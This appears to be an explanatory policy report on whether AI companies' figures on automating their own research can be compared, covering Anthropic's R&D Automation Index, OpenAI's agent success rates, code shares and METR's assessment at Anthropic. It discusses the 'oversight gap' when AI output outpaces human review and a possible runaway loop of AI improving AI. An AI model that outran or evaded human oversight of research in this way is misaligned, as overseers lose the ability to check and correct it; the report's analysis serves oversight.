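# Does governance of automated AI research need figures that can be compared across developers?

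## What do companies report about automated AI research, and what would make the figures comparable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of making AI systems more capable and safer, and AI systems now do part of it. They write code for experiments, filter training data and grade other models' answers. Leading developers intend to give them far more of this work, and some now publish figures on their progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its measurements under different headings: what goes into research, how researchers work and what comes out.

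A government could use such figures to rank the companies or to track each company over time. The figures can meet a much lower standard if they are used only for tracking.

### The work, and the part that AI does

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, collect data and build the simulated environments in which models train. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides roughly the same work into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

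Toner and colleagues classify writing the code for an experiment as engineering, while Chan and colleagues classify it as part of experiment design. A company that had automated only coding could therefore truthfully report progress in either engineering or experiment design.

_Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, breaks AI research down in much more detail. It is named after O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to track automation. Epoch AI's researchers found the database's entry for computer scientists too vague to track automation in AI research, so they listed over sixty tasks in six categories, including watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong. They rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, a person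 makes a high-level request, AI completes most of the task, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. The researchers call the ratings quite subjective and ask readers to correct the list. They hope it will give developers a common vocabulary, but developers would still need a common way to measure automation.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The degree of automation can range from a scientist asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a company letting teams of AI agents run every stage. The automation share is the part of a company's AI research that AI performs or leads.

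### Why governments care

One worry is that faster research would give public institutions less time to understand and respond to new technology, which takes them years. Chan and colleagues add that AI may accelerate safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. Dangerous capabilities could then arrive before the safeguards against them. Outsiders might also learn of these changes late, because developers often use new models internally before releasing them.

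Toner and colleagues wrote their report after a July 2025 workshop where people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society discussed these prospects. Participants broadly agreed that a runaway feedback loop, in which AI improves AI ever faster, is possible and warrants preparation now, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is. Some observers see today's tools as little more than a continuation of earlier improvements in programming languages. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) nonetheless identify the degree to which AI is accelerating AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains.

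The other worry is oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as people understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their term "oversight gap" means the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap because AI systems can produce more code and experiments than staff have time to review, and staff who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But it can also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs and researchers with less routine work have more time for checking. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger at a given company, and the transparency laws passed so far require companies to disclose very little about this.

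### A high share does not mean a high speed

Acceleration is how much faster AI progresses because AI helps to produce it. An invented example shows why it can't be inferred from the automation share.

Suppose a research team needs ten tasks and 20 working days to get from an idea to a result it trusts. Nine of the tasks, mostly coding and running tests, take ten days in total. The tenth, in which the lead scientist works out which results to believe and what to try next, takes the other ten days. AI then takes over the nine tasks and finishes them in one day. The automation share, counted by tasks, is 90 percent, but the cycle still takes 11 days, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if AI did the nine tasks instantly, the team would only work twice as fast as before.

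Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a part *p* of the original working time by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here *p* is one half and *s* is ten, so the half of the work that humans do limits the overall speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the same effect inside the company, where human code review became a new bottleneck as AI helped staff push more code around.

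If AI also learns the lead scientist's task and does it in a day, the share rises only from 90 to 100 percent, while the cycle drops from 11 days to two. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. A regulator who watched only the share would have been alarmed too early, and then not alarmed enough when the last task was automated.

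The example also shows that a team can honestly report different shares for the same week, depending on how it defines the share. After the first step, the team's share was 90 percent by number of tasks, but 50 percent by the working time that the tasks used to take.

Real research doesn't consist of ten fixed tasks. Toner and colleagues describe a pattern in which every round of automation uncovers new work that only people can do. Progress may then be very fast while people stay central, and AI's share of the work could stay flat. In another of their scenarios, AI takes over more and more of the work, but each improvement takes more effort than the last, and capabilities level off early. A rising share is as consistent with that scenario as with an explosion in capabilities.

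Measuring acceleration directly is no easier, because it means showing that models improve faster because AI does the research. They may also improve faster because a company buys more chips or finds better data. Chan and colleagues point out that even a well-measured gain in efficiency cannot show which of these causes produced it.

### Trends, baselines and three degrees of comparability

The easiest way to use a company's figure is to compare it with the same company's earlier figures. A company's own trend is the change in one of its figures over time, measured by a method that stays the same. A declared baseline is the period or level that the company names in advance and measures later change against. If the company chose its starting month afterwards, it could pick one that made the trend look steeper or gentler. Chan and colleagues quote an example from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,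 the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, under which OpenAI judges certain models by how much they help its researchers relative to a "2024 baseline".

In a footnote about one of its tests, Anthropic gives a good argument for looking at trends. The test has a model rewrite training code to make it run faster, and the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left. The company therefore advises readers not to anchor on the absolute multiple and finds it more informative to compare successive models on the same task. The same reasoning applies to automation shares, because a measure's quirks largely cancel out when a company applies it twice in the same way.

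The quirks in two companies' figures cancel only partly, or not at all, when the figures are compared. For example, two invented developers, Alder and Birch, both declare January as their baseline.

| Company | What it counts | January | July | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Tasks in which AI did a large part | 40% | 60% | Up by half |
| Birch | Tasks that AI did from start to finish | 10% | 15% | Up by half |

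Figures are comparable in direction if they show at which companies the measured quantity is rising. Here it is rising at both companies, and to know this a regulator needs only the assurance that neither changed its method between January and July.

Growth figures are comparable if they show which company is rising faster. Alder's and Birch's shares both rose by half, so their growth looks equal. This is informative only if a rise by half stands for about the same change in the laboratory under both counting rules, which somebody would have to check. The regulator also has to decide whether to express growth as a proportion or in percentage points, since Alder gained 20 points and Birch gained five. Shares also cannot exceed 100 percent, so Alder's can rise by half only once more, however quickly its research changes.

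Figures are comparable in level if they show which company has automated more of its research. Alder's 60 percent and Birch's 15 percent don't show this, because Birch counts by a stricter rule. If an auditor applied Birch's rule to Alder's records, the result might be 30 percent, or 15, or 5. To compare levels, the companies would have to count the same kinds of tasks by the same rule and give them the same weights.

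Comparable figures do exist for the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems) into a single capability score per model, on one scale for all developers. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch set the scale by fixing one older model at 130 and another at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses only benchmark results. It therefore measures models rather than the research that produced them, and a sudden rise could come from automated research or from a larger training run.

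### Two positions

One argument for comparable figures is equal treatment. A regulator that imposes a costly duty on Alder but not on Birch has to give a reason, and a difference in how the two companies count is a poor one. Another argument is that some dangers arise from how companies react to each other. If each developer automates faster because it fears its rivals, no single company's figures will show why. A government that wants to know how much of the whole industry's research AI now does also needs a way to combine the companies' figures.

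Some of the support for comparable figures comes from people who want companies to start collecting the data. Sarma and colleagues ask companies to develop standardised monitoring now, in formats that would allow wider sharing if coordination became necessary. They see a collective action problem, because a company that measures and discloses alone may give information to competitors or invite regulation. Some industry or government coordination may therefore be needed to establish baseline practices. OpenAI says that the law should require AI companies to track and publish such indicators, and hopes for shared measurement norms. Anthropic says that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, and that kind of promise depends on checks that work across companies. On automation shares, Anthropic concedes that the line between AI that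 collaborates and AI that leads is subjective, and that comparing laboratories takes a uniform method and third-party verification, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The opposing view is that each company's own trend is enough, because the danger arises inside a company, when its agents produce more than its people can check or its research advances faster than its safeguards. If that happened at Birch, a higher number at Alder would not reduce the danger. Birch's overseers need early notice that Birch is changing, and they can get it if Birch measures the same way each time against a stated baseline.

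The methods may also differ for good reasons. Chan and colleagues note that companies organise their research differently, so even categories of computing use may not match across companies. A rule that forced every company into the same categories could fit some of them badly, and the resulting figures would have false precision, meaning they would be stated more exactly than their method can support. Toner and colleagues raise a related concern about legal disclosure duties in general, which is that a requirement written into law may outlast the understanding it was based on.

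Chan and colleagues warn that, without standardised protocols, comparing companies' figures or adding them up could mislead. This warning can be used to argue either for writing the protocols or for not comparing or adding up the figures at all. Which response is right depends on whether governments face decisions that they cannot make by looking at each company separately.

Supporters of comparable figures can name three uses that might require them. The first is a uniform threshold, a level above which a duty applies to any company. Sarma and colleagues suggest a number of this general kind for planners, who they say should revise any assumption of slow progress if AI comes to substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. If that percentage were a legal trigger, the duty would apply to Alder but not to Birch, perhaps only because they count differently. The second use is race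 monitoring, which means watching whether competition is driving companies to automate faster. The third is an industry aggregate, a single figure for the whole industry built from several companies' reports, which Chan and colleagues mention as a form in which governments might gather sensitive data in confidence. These uses may not all require the same degree of comparability. For instance, growth in companies' figures might reveal a race even when a regulator can learn nothing from their levels.

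## Can the figures published so far be compared?

Of the figures that AI companies had published by November 2026, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's can be compared, and only on the direction of change. Both show AI doing more of the research as the year went on. They don't show which company has automated more or which is automating faster. Google has published too little for a comparison with either.

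The main figures, listed in the table below, look as if they could be ranked together. The last row comes from *The Real World vs the Graphs* and is the writer Ramez Naam's reading of a chart that Google released with its Gemini Argon model.

| Company | Figure | What the company counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI leads 26% | AI research and development work | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI wrote over 80% | Code merged into the company's code base | May 2026 |
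| OpenAI | Agents succeed at 46% | Tasks of two to four hours that staff gave to agents | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agents succeed at 35% | Tasks of four to eight hours that staff gave to agents | October 2026 |
| Google | Agents succeed at 80% | Tasks of about nine minutes | One period in 2026 |

Hardly any two of these percentages are shares of the same thing. Only OpenAI's and Google's are even the same kind of measure.

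### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index as a prototype on 17 September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Most of Anthropic's work falls into AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task and a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what work the problem required, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a human. Anthropic found no work at that level.

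To build the index, Anthropic sampled 20 percent of its staff and drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, including Slack messages. It sorted the tasks into 542 groups, some broad and some narrow. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that 378 of the groups are in the narrowest tier. Anthropic then froze the list so that later readings would cover the same kinds of work. Claude, its own model, examined how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model then assigned the level.

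By this method, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Soni's Reuters story, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives a slightly different starting point, 1 percent in March.

That small discrepancy makes a large difference to any growth rate. A rise from 1 percent to 26 percent is a 26-fold increase, but a rise from half a percent to 26 percent is a 52-fold increase. A company that went from 10 to 60 percent would have grown only sixfold, although its share of AI-led work would have risen by about twice as many percentage points. Proportional growth is therefore nearly useless for comparing companies when one starts near zero. Measuring growth in percentage points avoids this problem, but the companies' counting rules would still differ.

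### What the agreement test implies

Anthropic tested whether Claude's ratings matched those of its staff. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 percent of the time. Two staff members chose the same level only 35 percent of the time.

The last of these figures matters most for comparing companies. People at one company, using one scale, disagreed about the exact level almost two times out of three. Agreement would be unlikely to be higher between companies with different habits and tools.

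Claude could have scored better than the staff without being more accurate. Suppose that 60 percent of a large research team would rate a task AL3, 20 percent AL2 and 20 percent AL4. A rater who always answered AL3 would match 60 percent of the team, while two people picked at random would match each other only 44 percent of the time. Claude could therefore do better than a typical colleague by giving the typical answer. Doing so makes it a steadier rater, which is useful, but doesn't establish where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" should be.

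The headline share depends on the distinction between AL3 and AL4, which are only one level apart, so the 97 percent figure offers little reassurance about it. Since more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and 26 percent was at AL4, at least 64 percent must have been at AL3. A second company with the same work and AI tools, but a slightly more generous rater who put a quarter of those AL3 tasks at AL4, would report that AI leads at least 42 percent of its research. A third identical company, whose rater moved a quarter of the AL4 tasks down to AL3, would report just under 20 percent. No rating at either company would differ from Anthropic's by more than one level, yet one share would be more than twice the other.

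A larger sample wouldn't help much if a rater is consistently generous, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of tasks but a bias in one direction doesn't.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could reproduce the index with its own data and outside validation. That seems right, but using the same method would not by itself make the resulting shares comparable. If OpenAI built such an index, it would draw tasks from its own records, sort them into its own groups and perhaps have one of its own models rate them. Any of these steps could create a gap between OpenAI's share and Anthropic's. The grouping alone could matter a good deal. If every group counted equally, a company that split its coding work into 200 groups would give coding far more weight than one that split it into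 50.

Outside validators could measure at least one of these differences by having both companies' models rate the same sample of tasks. If one model consistently gave higher ratings, they could correct for it. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Until someone runs such a check, readers could compare whether the two companies' indexes are rising or falling, but not which is higher.

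### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI measures how often coding agents succeed, counting only the tasks that its researchers give them. In its report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The task lengths are also estimates.

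OpenAI described the basic method in its first report, of 6 September. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and the company counts only tasks for which it can establish the outcome. It also leaves out any point on its success chart that rests on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These precautions are sensible, but they may overstate how often the agents succeed. A task with a clear outcome, such as getting a test to pass, may also be easier for an agent than one where researchers would disagree about whether the result was good.

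OpenAI's September and November figures may also rest on different definitions of success. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, so an agent could get credit for a task it finished with help. In November, OpenAI presented its headline figures as tasks that agents complete on their own. Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its methodology by then. A reader who put both sets of figures in one series could mistake a change in method for a change in the research.

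Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, also reports 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments in which models train and take tests. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, all between August and October.

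Because success rates vary this widely between tasks, the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks the researchers hand over. Suppose half of a team's requests are for monitoring and half are for serving code. At OpenAI's success rates, 52 percent of the team's requests would succeed. If monitoring then grew to 80 percent of requests, overall success would rise to 68 percent, even though the agents had not improved at either task.

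The Russian article reports that OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work, so the success rate could stay flat or even fall while AI takes over more of the research. Two companies with equally good agents could also report very different success rates if one company's staff are more cautious about what they delegate.

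### 26 percent at Anthropic and 46 percent at OpenAI

Anthropic's figure is a share of all the research work it measured, while OpenAI's is a share of the work that people had already chosen to give to agents. These two numbers therefore don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

Two invented teams show how much this matters. Each has 100 tasks of equal length.

| Team | Tasks given to agents | Tasks that agents complete | Success rate | Share of all tasks done by AI |
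|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 18 | 90% | 18% |
| Adventurous | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40% |

The cautious team has the higher success rate, but the adventurous team has automated more than twice as much of its work. The automation share is the success rate multiplied by the fraction of all work that staff delegate. For OpenAI, the calculation would require that fraction for each kind and length of task, since the 46 percent figure applies only to tasks of two to four hours. Even then, the result would not measure the same thing as Anthropic's index, because Anthropic can count a task as AI-led while a person supervises and corrects the work.

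OpenAI published something that looks closer to a breakdown of all research. In September it sorted the output of its coding agents using Epoch AI's task list, which comes from the same project as the automation levels Anthropic used. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had also grown a lot, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

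But OpenAI measured this output in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to run an experiment that a scientist then cancels in one sentence. Token counts show where agents produce the most text, which isn't the same as where they do the most important work, and they don't measure the work that people do without agents. So nobody can convert one company's figures into the other's, even though both companies drew on the same source.

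A regulator could still fairly conclude from these figures that automation is increasing at both companies. Anthropic's share rose between February and August, and OpenAI's success rates rose between March and October. OpenAI's rise would be weak evidence on its own, given the warning about delegation, since staff might have kept giving agents the easy tasks and stopped giving them hard ones. However, agent use at OpenAI also rose sharply over the same months. When agents succeed more often and people use them much more, AI is probably doing more of the research. The regulator couldn't say which company's automation is increasing faster, because OpenAI's rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months while Anthropic's share grew at least 26-fold in about six, and neither number helps to interpret the other.

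### Shares of code

Code seems easier to compare, because companies store it and keep records of who changed it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, meaning code added to its shared code base, usually after a review. Google instead reports the AI-written share of its "new code".

AI's share of new code and its share of merged code can be the same or quite different, depending on what counts as new code. Suppose that in one week a team's agents write 900 lines and its engineers write 100, and reviewers accept 400 of the agents' lines and all of the engineers' lines. AI has then written 80 percent of the merged code. It has written 90 percent of the new code if that means every line written, but the two shares are identical if "new code" means only the lines that reviewers accepted. A company also needs a rule for lines that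 an agent drafted and a person rewrote, or that a person began and a tool completed.

The scope differs as well. Google's code runs a search engine, an email service and a phone operating system, among other products, so its company-wide share is a poor measure of automation in AI research, which may be higher or lower. A count limited to the teams that develop models would fit the question better, but somebody would still have to decide which teams and code repositories to include.

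Even if developers defined their figures in the same way, the share of code that AI writes would not show how much of the research it leads. Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code in May, yet three months later it led only 26 percent of the company's research and development work. Writing code is only one part of research, and AI can write it under close direction. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. That estimate was a guess, but it suggests that two companies with equal code shares might be getting very different amounts of useful work from their agents.

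Code shares could be used to compare whether each company's figure is rising or falling, if both companies published them regularly and kept their counting rules the same. The comparison would cover only coding, not research as a whole.

### Agents, dollars and computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how heavily they use agents. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. OpenAI counts "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of agent activity. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the Russian article gives a later figure of 5.7 per researcher per day.

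Simple arithmetic makes these figures a little easier to compare. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents run around the clock, they complete 90,000 agent-workdays every day. To get a figure per researcher, one would divide this by the number of researchers, but definitions are again a problem. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Anthropic's agents do engineering work as well as research, so the right number to divide by isn't obvious. Agent hours also don't measure a fixed amount of work, because an agent that takes twice as long over the same task records twice as many hours.

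OpenAI's spending figures value its agents' work at API list prices, the rates it charges outside customers, and don't represent money it paid. By this measure, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work per day in October, up 62 percent from September, and a tenth of researchers used more than $23,000 worth per day. If OpenAI halved its list prices, these figures would halve without any change in the research. Comparing dollar figures between companies would therefore mean comparing their prices as well as their use of agents.

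The two companies have also published figures on safety work, but Anthropic's are shares of computing power, while OpenAI's is a growth rate for staff time. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety, and that the share was about 12 percent for research carried out by AI. OpenAI reported that the documented time its staff spent on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September.

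Another company's figure for the share of computing power used for safety would be comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent only if both companies classified work that serves two purposes the same way. Soni reports that Anthropic counts computing power as capability work when it advances safety and capability equally. A company that counted such work as safety would report a higher share for the same research.

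### Outsiders compare the companies anyway

In a November 2026 article, Naam asked whether forecasts of AI progress match what happens inside AI companies. He had no common definitions to work with, but he found two companies with usable data. OpenAI had published success rates for tasks of different lengths, and Google had published a similar chart.

From these, Naam estimated the longest tasks at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, a figure known as a time horizon. Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so one can draw a curve through the success rates and find the length at which it crosses 80 percent. He puts that length at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.

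These two figures come closer than any other published pair to allowing a comparison of level, but they still can't be used to rank the companies. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use. He describes only that figure as adjusted, so some of the gap may come from the adjustment.

A fairly small difference in how the companies judge success could also account for the whole gap. In OpenAI's October data, the success rate falls by 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%, when task length doubles. If it falls about as steeply among shorter tasks, a stricter classifier that lowered the success rate by nine points would cut the time horizon from 16 minutes to nine. Anthropic's agreement test gives little reason to expect two companies' judges to agree that closely.

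The lengths are also uncertain, because they depend on whose working time the company has in mind. Naam points out that an expert may finish a task in as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. If one company estimated the time for its own specialists and the other for an ordinary programmer, the same task would fall into different bands.

Google's chart also covers only one period, so it shows neither the direction nor the rate of change. The two developers' figures can't be compared in any way yet, but a second chart from Google, made in the same way, would be enough to compare the direction of change.

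Naam left Anthropic out almost entirely because the company had not released data this detailed. Outside investigators can't easily fill the gap. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

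Outsiders can reach very different forecasts depending on which company's figures they use. Naam, working from OpenAI's and Google's success rates, concludes that AI is improving much more slowly at real research tasks than prominent forecasts suggest. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes him as projecting that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. The forecasts may differ because the companies really differ or because they measure different things. An automation share can rise quickly as AI takes the lead in more kinds of supervised task, even if agents working alone still fail at many short tasks.

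None of this undermines Naam's main argument. He compares the two companies' time horizons with those predicted from their models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds the predictions too high by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If either company's figure were off by a factor of two, the predictions would still be far too high, but the order of OpenAI and Google could be reversed.

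## How much can a regulator learn from one company's own trend?

A company's figure can be far too high and still correctly show how fast its research is changing. This is the main argument for letting each company keep its own method, and simple algebra shows when the argument holds.

Let *X* be the true value of whatever the company wants to measure. Take uplift, which is how many times as much work researchers get done with AI as they would without it. If the company's method is always off by the same factor, *k*, the company reports *M* = *kX*. A regulator who wants the trend divides the report for a later time *t* by the report for the baseline period:

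*M*(*t*) / *M*(0) = *kX*(*t*) / *kX*(0) = *X*(*t*) / *X*(0)

The bias cancels, so the regulator gets the true trend without knowing *k*.

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers 1.2 times as productive in the baseline year and 2.4 times as productive a year later. The researchers always overstate their uplift by half, so *k* is 1.5, and the company reports 1.8 and then 3.6. Both figures are too high, but the second is twice the first, as with the true figures. A company with the same true figures and a *k* of 0.8 would report 0.96, as if AI slowed its researchers down, and then 1.92, which is also double. A regulator watching either company would know that uplift had doubled and could ask whether human reviewers were keeping up.

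The argument fails if *k* changes between the two reports. The trend then becomes

*M*(*t*) / *M*(0) = [*k*(*t*) / *k*(0)] × [*X*(*t*) / *X*(0)]

| | True uplift | *k* | Reported uplift | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | |
| A year later, same bias | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.0-fold |
| A year later, larger bias | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.32 | 2.4-fold |

In the last row, *k* has risen to 1.8, and the company reports 2.4-fold growth although true uplift only doubled. The regulator couldn't detect this from the reports, because a company whose *k* stayed at 1.5 while its true uplift reached 2.88 would also report 4.32.

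A company's own trend can still reveal large changes when *k* varies somewhat, but it is a poor guide to small ones. If an auditor can establish that *k* moved by no more than 20 percent in either direction, a reported doubling means true growth of between 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold, and the regulator would want to know about growth anywhere in that range. With the same limit on *k*, a reported rise of 10 percent could actually be a fall of 8 percent.

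The bias also has to apply to the whole reported figure. Researchers might instead exaggerate only the extra work that AI lets them do. If AI adds 20 percent to their output in the baseline year and 140 percent a year later, and they overstate each gain by half, the company reports uplifts of 1.3 and 3.1. That is again growth of about 2.4-fold, although the true uplift only doubled. The 100 percent ceiling on automation shares causes a different problem. A company that reports 60 percent when the truth is 40 can't keep overstating by half once the truth reaches 80, because it would have to report 120 percent. Its *k* has to shrink, so its reported trend will be too flat.

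### Why the bias drifts

The easiest way to change *k* is to change a definition, and the change can look trivial. The forum post *wunan's shortform* quotes a summary of an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. A company that published the median one year and the mean the next could report growth of over 50 percent even if its staff's answers stayed the same. OpenAI appears to have switched from counting tasks that agents finished with help to counting tasks they finished alone, which could also distort a trend, probably downwards.

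A change in the work itself can also shift *k*. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as code written before 2025. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate in effect assumes a constant *k*. If agents need twice as many lines as people did to do the same job, eight times as much code is only four times as much working software.

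Surveys overstate uplift when AI makes low-value work worth doing. An agent may produce in ten minutes a set of charts that would take a person an eight-hour day. A researcher could honestly report this as a 48-fold speed-up, even though nobody would have made the charts by hand and the agent saved no time. As agents do more of this work, reported uplift rises faster than useful output.

Asking the same people about several dates at once can make their answers more consistent. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked how much AI tools increased the value that respondents produced around March 2026, and in one question also asked for estimates for March 2025 and March 2027. Each respondent probably uses the same idea of value for all three dates, so some of the bias should cancel when the estimates are compared. But people have to remember how useful last year's tools were, and those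 tools may seem worse in hindsight than they did at the time.

When an AI model does the rating, replacing it can also shift *k*. Anthropic's automation index depends on Claude's ratings, and the company replaces its models every few months. If a new version gives slightly higher ratings, the share of AI-led work will rise even if the research stays the same. Anthropic froze its task list to avoid a similar problem, but the list will fit the work less well as agents take on kinds of tasks that nobody did in July.

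A company that changes its method could run the old and new methods side by side for a while, as statisticians who compile price indexes do. If the old method gives an uplift of 3.6 for October and the new one gives 4.32, the company can divide later readings by 1.2 to continue the old series. This works only for changes the company knows about. It may not notice that staff have become more enthusiastic about AI and now answer the same question more generously.

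### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's investigation at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn from a single company. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi quotes METR's summary of the data it could see:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing power
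- computing power used for training, and headcount
- lines of code, and spending on AI agents over time
- staff surveys and internal documents on what AI had contributed on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. It also assigned METR two of its researchers, whom METR believes to be the company's best-informed people on the subject.

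METR's main measure was how fast Anthropic's models improve. It used AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

METR's overall conclusion is a little more cautious. Most of the team believed that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range reflects the team's judgement of all the evidence, including the possibility that the index is misleading. METR reports that its staff still disagreed.

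METR's benchmark estimate uses the same cancellation as the algebra above. Suppose a company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the index had used units half the size, the scores would have risen by 20 and then 38, and the ratio would be the same. Adding 50 points to every score wouldn't change it either. The ratio would change if the scale were stretched so that a point near the top took less real improvement than a point near the bottom.

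METR names possible errors in both directions. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress. But it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. There are also reasons to think Anthropic improved its models unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

METR did all this without knowing how many agents OpenAI runs or how Google counts its code. It needed a long record from one company and a capability scale that stayed the same over that period. That scale, AECI, is adapted from an index that covers every developer's models, but METR compared Anthropic's models only with earlier Anthropic models. For this purpose, a government would need at most a common scale for the models, not common measures of the research.

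### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had already published lower estimates of the speed-up. According to Zvi, the company put it at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 don't show that the speed-up itself was growing quickly. The 1.5 was a minimum, and the 1.7 lies well inside METR's confidence interval. METR also used more models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its estimate exceeds the 1.7 because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

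The added internal models are still important evidence. Zvi thinks Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. A regulator who relied on public releases might therefore have missed the change in rate, or seen it months later. A company's own trend should include internal models from the start, because adding them halfway through changes the method.

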